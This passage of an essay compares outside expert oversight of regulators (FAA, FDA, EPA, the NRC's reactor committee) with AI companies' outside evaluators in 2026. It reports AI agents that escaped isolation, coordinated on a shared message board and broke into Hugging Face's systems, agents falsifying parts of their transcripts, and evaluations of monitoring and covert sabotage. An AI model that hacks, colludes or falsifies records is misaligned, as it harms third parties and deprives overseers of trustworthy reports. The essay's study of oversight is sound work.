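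The other dispute was about lightning protection on Boeing's larger 787. The company had removed some of the copper foil that protects the wing, which contains fuel. FAA specialists rejected the change in 2019, Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision. By then Boeing had built about 40 aircraft with less foil. It said the wing's other protections were sufficient.

No MAX has crashed because of a severed rudder cable, and lightning has not destroyed a 787. The specialists have therefore not been proved right, but this is only weak evidence that the managers were right, because both dangers are rare. The House staff described the decisions as favouring Boeing's business interests, though managers may also have believed that the remaining risk was small.

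An FAA survey that ended in February 2020 suggests that such disputes affected more than a few people. Of the certification staff who replied, 56% thought outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee complained that managers gave no "explanation about why a different decision was made". Only a quarter of the safety organisation's staff took part, and those with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

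These specialists worked for the FAA, so they were not independent scientific advisers. Their experience shows that technical knowledge and a place inside the regulator do not ensure that specialists are heard if managers can overrule them without giving reasons. No outside committee reviewed MCAS before the crashes, so the case does not show that the FAA rejected outside advice on the system. Such a committee might not have found the flaw, because its members, like the FAA's training specialists, would have needed to know about the redesign and the simulator test.

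### An international review and a new law

After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the plane's flight controls. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019 that the FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers for about 1,500 company representatives, and the reviewers doubted that it had enough staff or experience. They recommended that the FAA take a more direct part in safety-critical work and let the representatives speak to its engineers without fear of punishment.

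Another committee, appointed by the transportation secretary, was less critical. In January 2020 it concluded that delegation was an appropriate and effective way to certify aircraft, though it recommended improvements. This conclusion was about the whole system, whereas the House investigation looked only at Boeing.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they showed a steep angle. Pilots now had to train in a simulator.

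In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed many of the failures in the MAX case:

- The FAA must approve each new company representative.
- Companies may not interfere with representatives' work or stop them from talking to FAA staff.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
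- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a new critical feature before it delegates findings on that feature.

The law also lets manufacturers and the FAA staff involved appeal certification decisions. A senior official must answer each appeal in writing, with reasons, and officials must disclose any private contact with the manufacturer about it. This is close to a duty to respond, but it does not extend to outside scientists.

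### The 2024 panel and the return of some powers

The same law required an independent panel to examine safety at manufacturers with delegated powers. The panel's report on Boeing, published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. One member was Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His sister had died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, which gave him an obvious personal stake, but the panel also included people from airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA.

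The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives and reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. The panel also found that some employees hesitated to report safety problems because they feared retaliation, and that many did not know how the reporting systems worked. The FAA now had to approve new representatives, but it still did not pay them.

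A different safety problem appeared in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing, and the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

The FAA had already taken back one of Boeing's delegated powers, the issuing of airworthiness certificates. Each new aircraft needs one to show that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had issued them itself for every new MAX since 2019 and every new 787 since 2022. The Alaska aircraft was only a few months old, so government staff had made the final check, and they did not discover that the bolts behind a cabin wall were missing.

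In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authority to do delegated work for three years. That September it let the company resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The agency said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production, where they might see a mistake before other parts covered it. But these certificates only confirm that an aircraft matches its approved design. MCAS was built as Boeing had designed it in the aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, so neither Boeing nor the FAA would have found the flaw through this kind of check.

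## What the law protects: US advisory committees, 2010–2026

The US federal government has about a thousand outside committees that advise its agencies on many subjects, though none examined the 737 MAX's flight software. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most of these committees. Since 2017, administrations of both parties have dismissed advisers in large numbers. These dismissals have tested how much protection the law gives when a government wants different advice or less of it.

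### Rules on balance and openness

Under the 1972 act, an agency must give each committee a written charter and announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Meetings are normally open, and the public can see the minutes and papers. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The agency must also keep the appointing official and any special interest from improperly influencing the committee's advice.

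The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not require an agency to follow or respond to a committee's advice, and it does not protect members from being removed. Under government-wide rules, a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee can usually meet in private.

A committee's survival depends on who created it. A committee that an agency sets up on its own authority normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it, and the agency can end it sooner. In 2025 the Energy Department replaced six such committees with one, and an under secretary appointed its members, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Office of Science Advisory Committee Members*.

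Only Congress can abolish a committee that it created by statute, but the committee's members have less protection from dismissal. In 1987 Congress set up a board of outside experts to check the Energy Department's work on nuclear waste. E&E News reported in *Trump axes nuclear waste oversight panel* that the Trump administration dismissed members of that board in 2025.

### Drug advisers who vote in public

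The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines are safe and effective enough to sell. Its own doctors and statisticians review the evidence, and for some drugs it also consults a committee of outside experts. The committee hears from the company and the FDA's staff, then votes in public on questions the agency has written. Under a 2007 law, if the FDA does not send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee, it must explain why when it announces its decision.

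Because the votes are public, researchers can compare them with what the FDA did. Daval and colleagues (2023), in a study in JAMA Health Forum, collected the records of 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and matched the votes with the agency's later actions. Overall, the FDA acted in line with 88% of the votes. The figures for new drugs are more revealing when separated:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved | FDA did not approve |
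|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% | 3% |
| Negative | 33% | 67% |

The FDA almost always agreed when its advisers favoured a drug, and overruled them about a third of the time when they opposed one. It also consulted them less often, with the number of meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in each of 2020 and 2021.

The match between votes and decisions does not prove that the advisers influenced the FDA. The advisers and the FDA's staff read the same trial results, and a drug with strong results will usually persuade both. The staff may also influence the advisers, because the FDA publishes its staff's assessment before each meeting. A company can return with better evidence after a negative vote, so a later approval does not always mean that the FDA rejected the advice.

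The agency also chooses which drugs to send to a committee. If it sends mainly the difficult cases, the advisers may have more influence than the share of decisions they review suggests. If it avoids meetings where it expects opposition, the 88% leaves out the disagreements that matter most.

Staff assessments are a better test of the advisers' influence than the totals. If FDA staff favour a drug but the agency rejects it after the committee opposes it, the advisers probably made a difference. Staff favoured the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and the committee opposed it, but the FDA approved it.

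### Aducanumab

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested that both would fail. With more data, the company found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

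The FDA's committee met in November 2020. The agency's clinical reviewers supported the drug, but its statistical reviewer did not. Officials asked the advisers whether the successful trial on its own was strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different route, accelerated approval. This allows a drug onto the market if it improves an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, on condition that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. For aducanumab, that measure was the removal of amyloid. The committee had not voted on whether removing amyloid was likely to predict a benefit, and an FDA official had told the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in that way. Three of the advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later helped write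 the study of FDA votes. He therefore has a stake in the subject, but anyone can check the study's counts against public records.

The FDA published its reasons, so it did roughly what a duty to respond would require. But those reasons rested on a question that its advisers never had a proper chance to consider. A duty to respond is weaker if an agency can change the grounds for its decision after its advisers have met.

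Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, restricted payment for aducanumab to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would abandon the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so nobody found out whether it helped patients. A similar drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, and an FDA committee backed it unanimously in 2023. That result partly supports the FDA's view of amyloid, but the advisers had judged the evidence for aducanumab, and that evidence was still contradictory when Biogen abandoned the drug.

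### Dismissals at the Environmental Protection Agency

Congress created the EPA's two main scientific committees in the 1970s. The Science Advisory Board covers all the agency's work, and a seven-member committee advises on air pollution standards.

In October 2017 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on its committees. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years, and that advisers should be independent of the agency. The concern was legitimate, because a scientist whose laboratory depends on an agency's money may hesitate to criticise it. But Pruitt did not bar people who worked for the industries the EPA regulates, and he exempted grant-holders in state, local and tribal governments. The policy therefore mainly excluded university researchers.

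A federal judge in New York struck down the bar in February 2020, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled against it that April. The courts found that the EPA had not properly explained why it abandoned its earlier view that grants did not disqualify an adviser. The agency did not appeal. By then the policy had been in force for more than two years, and the EPA had filled many seats under it. The rulings left open whether courts would uphold a similar bar if the agency gave better reasons for it.

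In 2018 the EPA also disbanded a panel of specialists that was helping the air committee review the limit on fine particles, or soot. The former members met on their own the next year and recommended cutting the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. Most of the official committee favoured keeping the limit, and the EPA kept it in 2020. The EPA lowered the limit to 9 in 2024, under a new president. In November 2025, after another change of president, it asked a court to throw out the lower limit.

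The statutes kept both EPA committees in existence but did not prevent either administration from replacing everyone on them. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed the members of both committees, more than 40 people, and invited them to reapply. He said he wanted to undo the damage of the previous policy. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of both committees again.

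The law protects the air committee's advice more strongly. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must explain any important difference between a standard it proposes and the committee's recommendations. In 2006 the agency kept an annual soot limit of 15 micrograms although the committee had recommended 13 or 14. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back because the EPA had not adequately explained how the limit protected the public, and in 2012 the agency lowered the limit to 12. A new president had taken office in the meantime, so the ruling may not have been the only reason for the change. Still, the ruling forced the EPA to reconsider its decision, which the aducanumab advisers could not make the FDA do by resigning.

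### The reactor committee since May 2025

The ACRS had more legal protection than most advisory committees because, after the Fermi dispute, Congress passed a law requiring it to report publicly on every application for a power reactor. By custom, the NRC's staff also published a reply to the committee's recommendations.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It required the NRC to cut the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations", and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy". The president could not abolish the statutory obligations by order, but the NRC could withdraw the many other duties it had given the committee by regulation over the decades.

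The committee began carrying out the order in June 2025. It now takes up problems at operating reactors only when the NRC's commissioners refer them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026) lists only two such matters in January 2026: the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, and power increases of a kind no plant had tried before.

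On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that would make the reductions permanent. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

| | Before the order | Under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for new reactors | Committee reviews each one | Committee reviews each one, focusing on novel safety issues |
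| Applications to renew a licence | Committee reviews each one | Only if the commissioners ask |
| The NRC's safety research | Committee reviews it every three years | Only if the commissioners ask |
| Committee's proposals for new rules | Commissioners must respond within 90 days | No right to a response |
| Members | No more than 15 | Between 7 and 15 |

The loss of the duty to respond within 90 days may matter more than the time saved. That duty let the committee raise a general problem without waiting for an application. In 1966, the AEC persuaded the committee to withhold a warning of this kind about large reactors.

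The NRC also says that the committee's reviews do not cover subjects only loosely related to a plant's safety, including emergency planning outside the site. In 1966 the committee said that reactor owners and officials had paid too little attention to emergency planning, and its report eventually led to minimum requirements for every plant. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) counts this among the committee's notable achievements.

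The committee has nine members, down from fourteen in 2017 and twelve in 2023. It lists about a dozen fields in which it needs expertise, from nuclear fuel and earthquakes to human error. In January its members were dividing up fourteen reactor designs. The commissioners are still filling seats. They announced a new member that month, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) invited further candidates in May. The new minimum of seven members also gives modest protection, because the statute sets only a maximum.

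Congress may now lower the statutory minimum. In November the House passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*), but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November. The bill would direct the committee towards issues that are new, important to safety, directly related to reactor design and not settled in its earlier reviews. Some Democrats had objected to the bill in July (Patteson 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

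### Was the committee slowing reactors down?

The executive order argues that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without considering the harm of having less nuclear power. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and questioned the radiation model behind many of the NRC's rules, which assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk.

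Some critics of the administration's methods agree that the agency was slow. Adam Stein, an analyst at the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, found that since 2019 the commissioners had taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules, though their own procedures allow 18 to 60. But Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* also describes the ACRS as one of the agency's internal checks and argues for protecting it.

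Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that challenged the AEC over emergency cooling, disputes that regulation was the main obstacle to new reactors. He told Camacho for *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026) that the government was testing a theory popular in Silicon Valley. Safety advocates blame the shortage of new reactors on cheap natural gas and a lack of finance.

The committee's share of the delay seems to have been small. Bowen and colleagues, who include a former NRC chairman, Richard Meserve, measured the time between the staff's nearly final safety report and the committee's report on it. For eight projects that received combined licences to build and operate reactors, that interval averaged 2.5 months out of 85. Across the types of application they studied, the committee accounted for about 3% to 11% of the total time.

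These percentages leave out the hours that applicants and NRC staff spent preparing for the committee's meetings, which nobody has published. A review of the same length also takes up a larger share of the time as the rest of the process gets faster, and a 2.5-month review would take up 14% of an 18-month deadline. The committee has sped up too, taking 3.1 months to review the first of two similar test reactors designed by the company Kairos and 1.4 months to review the second.

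There is also evidence that some reviews added little. Since 2000 the NRC has approved six sites for possible future reactors, and the committee recommended a change in only one case, when it asked for more explanation of the danger from explosions on the Mississippi River. Bowen and colleagues accept that the committee need not examine every copy of a design it has already reviewed.

The committee's influence on new designs is easier to see. In 2020 it concluded that a small reactor designed by the company NuScale could operate safely, but it identified some unresolved risks, including one involving boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. If the water around the core contained too little boron, the chain reaction could restart after a shutdown. NuScale changed the design before submitting a more powerful version, and the committee then recommended approval.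 The committee also said that the NRC fully adopted about 85% of its recommendations in 2023, but this is weaker evidence of influence because the staff might have made the same decisions without them.

The NRC estimates that the new rule would save less than $400,000 a year, while the committee cost $5.4 million in 2023. The stronger argument for the rule is that experts should spend their limited time on unfamiliar reactors. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, has endorsed it. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, told a House hearing that he had found the committee very valuable but supported narrowing its work, and Maria Korsnick, the head of the industry's main lobby group, called it "a needed body", according to EIN Presswire's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*.

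### Who chooses what the committee reviews

Almost everyone accepts that the committee could skip some reviews. The main disagreement is over who decides which ones. In 1974 the AEC asked Congress to let its commissioners decide, and in 1975 the new NRC asked Congress to leave the decision to the committee. Neither proposal became law.

Bowen and colleagues prefer the 1975 version. The commissioners know less about the technical issues than the committee does, and would probably rely on advice from their staff, who may not want outsiders to check their work. The White House might also influence the choice. President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause, and other commissioners have told Congress they fear the same. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told Camacho that an agency that takes instructions from the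 White House or other agencies is not independent.

The administration's supporters reply that presidents are entitled to set an agency's direction, and Stein agrees that the NRC was never fully separate from politics. He points out that in 2011 four commissioners complained that the chairman, an Obama ally, had intimidated the staff and the ACRS. Ho Nieh, the current chairman, denies that the agency is rushing. He says people had discussed the ideas in the new rules for a very long time (Nuclear News, *Nuclear EOs*, 2026).

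White House control over new rules also affects what the committee can say in public. Since February 2025, the NRC has had to send draft rules to the White House before publishing them. Bowen and colleagues warned that keeping these drafts secret might conflict with the committee's duty to meet openly. In the four recent years they examined, the committee completely closed only about 7% of its meetings.

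In 2026 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards avoided the conflict by meeting with the staff in closed subcommittee sessions over about six months while the staff prepared a large revision of the licensing rules. The committee then discussed the revision at a full meeting in July and published its advice. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supported the changes overall but warned that their breadth and speed could leave gaps or contradictions.

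The draft guidance treated compliance with the main licensing rules as enough to guarantee several independent layers of protection. The committee replied that this was true of large water-cooled reactors, for which the rules were written, but not evidently of new types. It also asked how designers of very small reactors should allow for a power surge with no automatic shutdown, which could do much more damage than a loss of cooling.

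The NRC can still act on these points before it issues the final rule. It does not have to answer them, because the committee said in its letter that it was not requesting a response.

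## AI companies and their outside advisers and evaluators, 2019–2026

The ACRS reviews every application for a new reactor because Congress requires it to. Unless a law requires an audit, outsiders need permission to examine an unreleased AI model from the company that built it, so the company can decide who examines the model, for how long, and how much they may publish.

### Who decides about a model

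A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, decides for itself whether to train a model further, use it internally or release it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises senior managers, who make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with "internal and external experts" as one of many sources for the company's risk assessments, along with its own tests, market analyses and monitoring after release.

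Many of the older disputes set scientists against engineers, but in AI the two are often the same people. Researchers who study how a model behaves use much the same methods as those who build it, and many have worked both for developers and for outside groups. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A developer can hardly dismiss such researchers as strangers to the field, as Madarame dismissed Ishibashi, but the researchers may share some of the developer's assumptions.

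Outside evaluators also depend heavily on the developer. Japan's government seismologists could estimate the earthquake risk off Fukushima without TEPCO's help. Outsiders can't study an unreleased model independently, because the developer holds the model, its training data, the records of its behaviour and most of the expertise. After a release, they can query the model, but they usually can't see how the developer trained it.

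Advice that comes just before a release may also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported that the incident mainly involved a powerful research model that it used only internally. A committee that met before each release, as the FDA's committees do for some drugs, would probably not have reviewed that model yet.

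### Ethics councils and the Oversight Board

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019. Thousands of employees objected to one of its eight members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it, before it had given any advice.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, lasted longer. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted 8–4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. The company paused the project within days, but nine board members resigned.

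Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its outside body more power. The Oversight Board, launched in 2019, reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta must carry out its rulings. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may reject. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations wholly or in part. This figure has the same weakness as the FDA's 88%, since Meta may have intended to make some of the changes anyway.

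The Board had power over posts but did not control Meta's policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily.

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies and respond publicly to their every decision and recommendation. A company could not withdraw its body's funding and could remove members only for cause. Appointees of an outside trust already hold a majority on Anthropic's board of directors. But the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it.

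A developer would probably find binding rulings harder to accept than Meta did, because a ruling against a new model could cost the developer a large part of a year's income, whereas restoring or removing one post costs Meta almost nothing.

### From informal tests to published reviews

METR began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against treating this early work as an audit. To judge GPT-4 reliably, the testers would have needed to test the final version and train the model further themselves, because extra training can bring out abilities that a model doesn't show at first.

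By 2026 METR regularly tested models before release, but the companies still had a say in what it published. That June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In September, without payment, it assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but not whether the model would follow its developer's intentions. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, though METR approved the final wording.

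METR also publishes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company sets out its case about the dangers of its models. For the first review, in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. This is close to what the ACRS does, since the developer makes its argument in writing and outside experts publish their opinion of it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this material but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

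### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to examine the Hugging Face attack while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms in unusual detail. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days in its offices at the end of July. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

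OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The three of them had six days, so each would have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day. They had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they called "often-unreliable". They also thought a word that kept appearing in the messages was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the mistake might have reached the published report.

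METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could study and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. It could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigators could still say whether they thought the cuts mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report said so. Their private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public one.

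These terms did not prevent an embarrassing report. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used a shared message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But they also disclosed a conflict. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. In 1966 the ACRS had withheld its warning about large reactors partly because of a similar worry, that it would seem hostile to the industry.

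OpenAI published a separate report. It had consulted the security company CrowdStrike, but METR's team did not see the report in advance or check it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law for serious incidents.

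In a separate exercise that summer, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes stricter terms. The two worked with escorts for three weeks on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary released to the public. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it redacted.

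### The pledges of September 2026

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators, which OpenAI calls "embedded assessors", work inside a company with access to its internal models, data or staff.

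Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two were already business partners when Anthropic made this choice. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

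Accenture could therefore lose more than its fee if it displeases Anthropic. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. But Accenture has many other clients, so it depends less on Anthropic than Boeing's safety representatives depended on Boeing. It can also supply more people than a small nonprofit can. Anthropic has acknowledged that the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are unsettled.

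Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can dispute a redaction publicly, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

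Negotiation seems to have improved these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

Anthropic reserves these terms for the top level of a three-level system. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at that level with a review of one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator at the top level.

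Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with their own safety colleagues. Unlike bank inspectors, whom a bank cannot dismiss, METR holds its position under an agreement with the company it examines.

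### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of leaking secret model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outsider to disappear. A week later, the company dismissed all three. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach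 went beyond what the researchers had described, and that they were not dismissed for raising safety concerns.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking secrets. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

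OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Disappearing messages could have concealed a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy.

The two accounts may partly describe the same conduct. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which staff can read for signs of trouble. The researchers had warned colleagues about new designs that might be more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, and it would be hard to explain such a danger to an outside expert without revealing something about the design.

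Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may make other employees more cautious with evaluators. In the dispute over emergency cooling, the AEC's critics learned a great deal from laboratory staff and officials who had doubts. Two of them, Morris Rosen and Curtis Haire, lost their posts.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House.

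Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes the announcements at length, gives the most detail on Apollo. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke models into doing so.
3. Models have not tried it while OpenAI used them internally.
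4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts means little if monitors could not have noticed an attempt. Records may also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

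The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over what its employees can reveal.

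METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this task was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, if the two agree on the scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction could cover the kind of model most involved in the Hugging Face attack.

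Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training. Those researchers are the main audience for its work, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

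| Arrangement in 2026 | Time and staff | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face review | 6 days on site, 3 people | About 1,300 transcripts, agents' messages, some staff | None, but about $400,000 in free model use | Public report; OpenAI could redact any non-public findings |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, no end date reported | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | None, under METR's policy | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
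| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Not reported | More limited than METR's | Paid by Anthropic | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months, 6 people | Selected models and records, pre-approved staff | Not reported | Two reports; redactions, which Apollo can explain |
| METR at OpenAI, November agreement | Not reported | Records and saved versions from one training run | None, under METR's policy | Findings after redactions |
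| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks, perhaps 8 more in 2027 | Selected models, tests and researchers | Not reported | Nothing on internal-only models |
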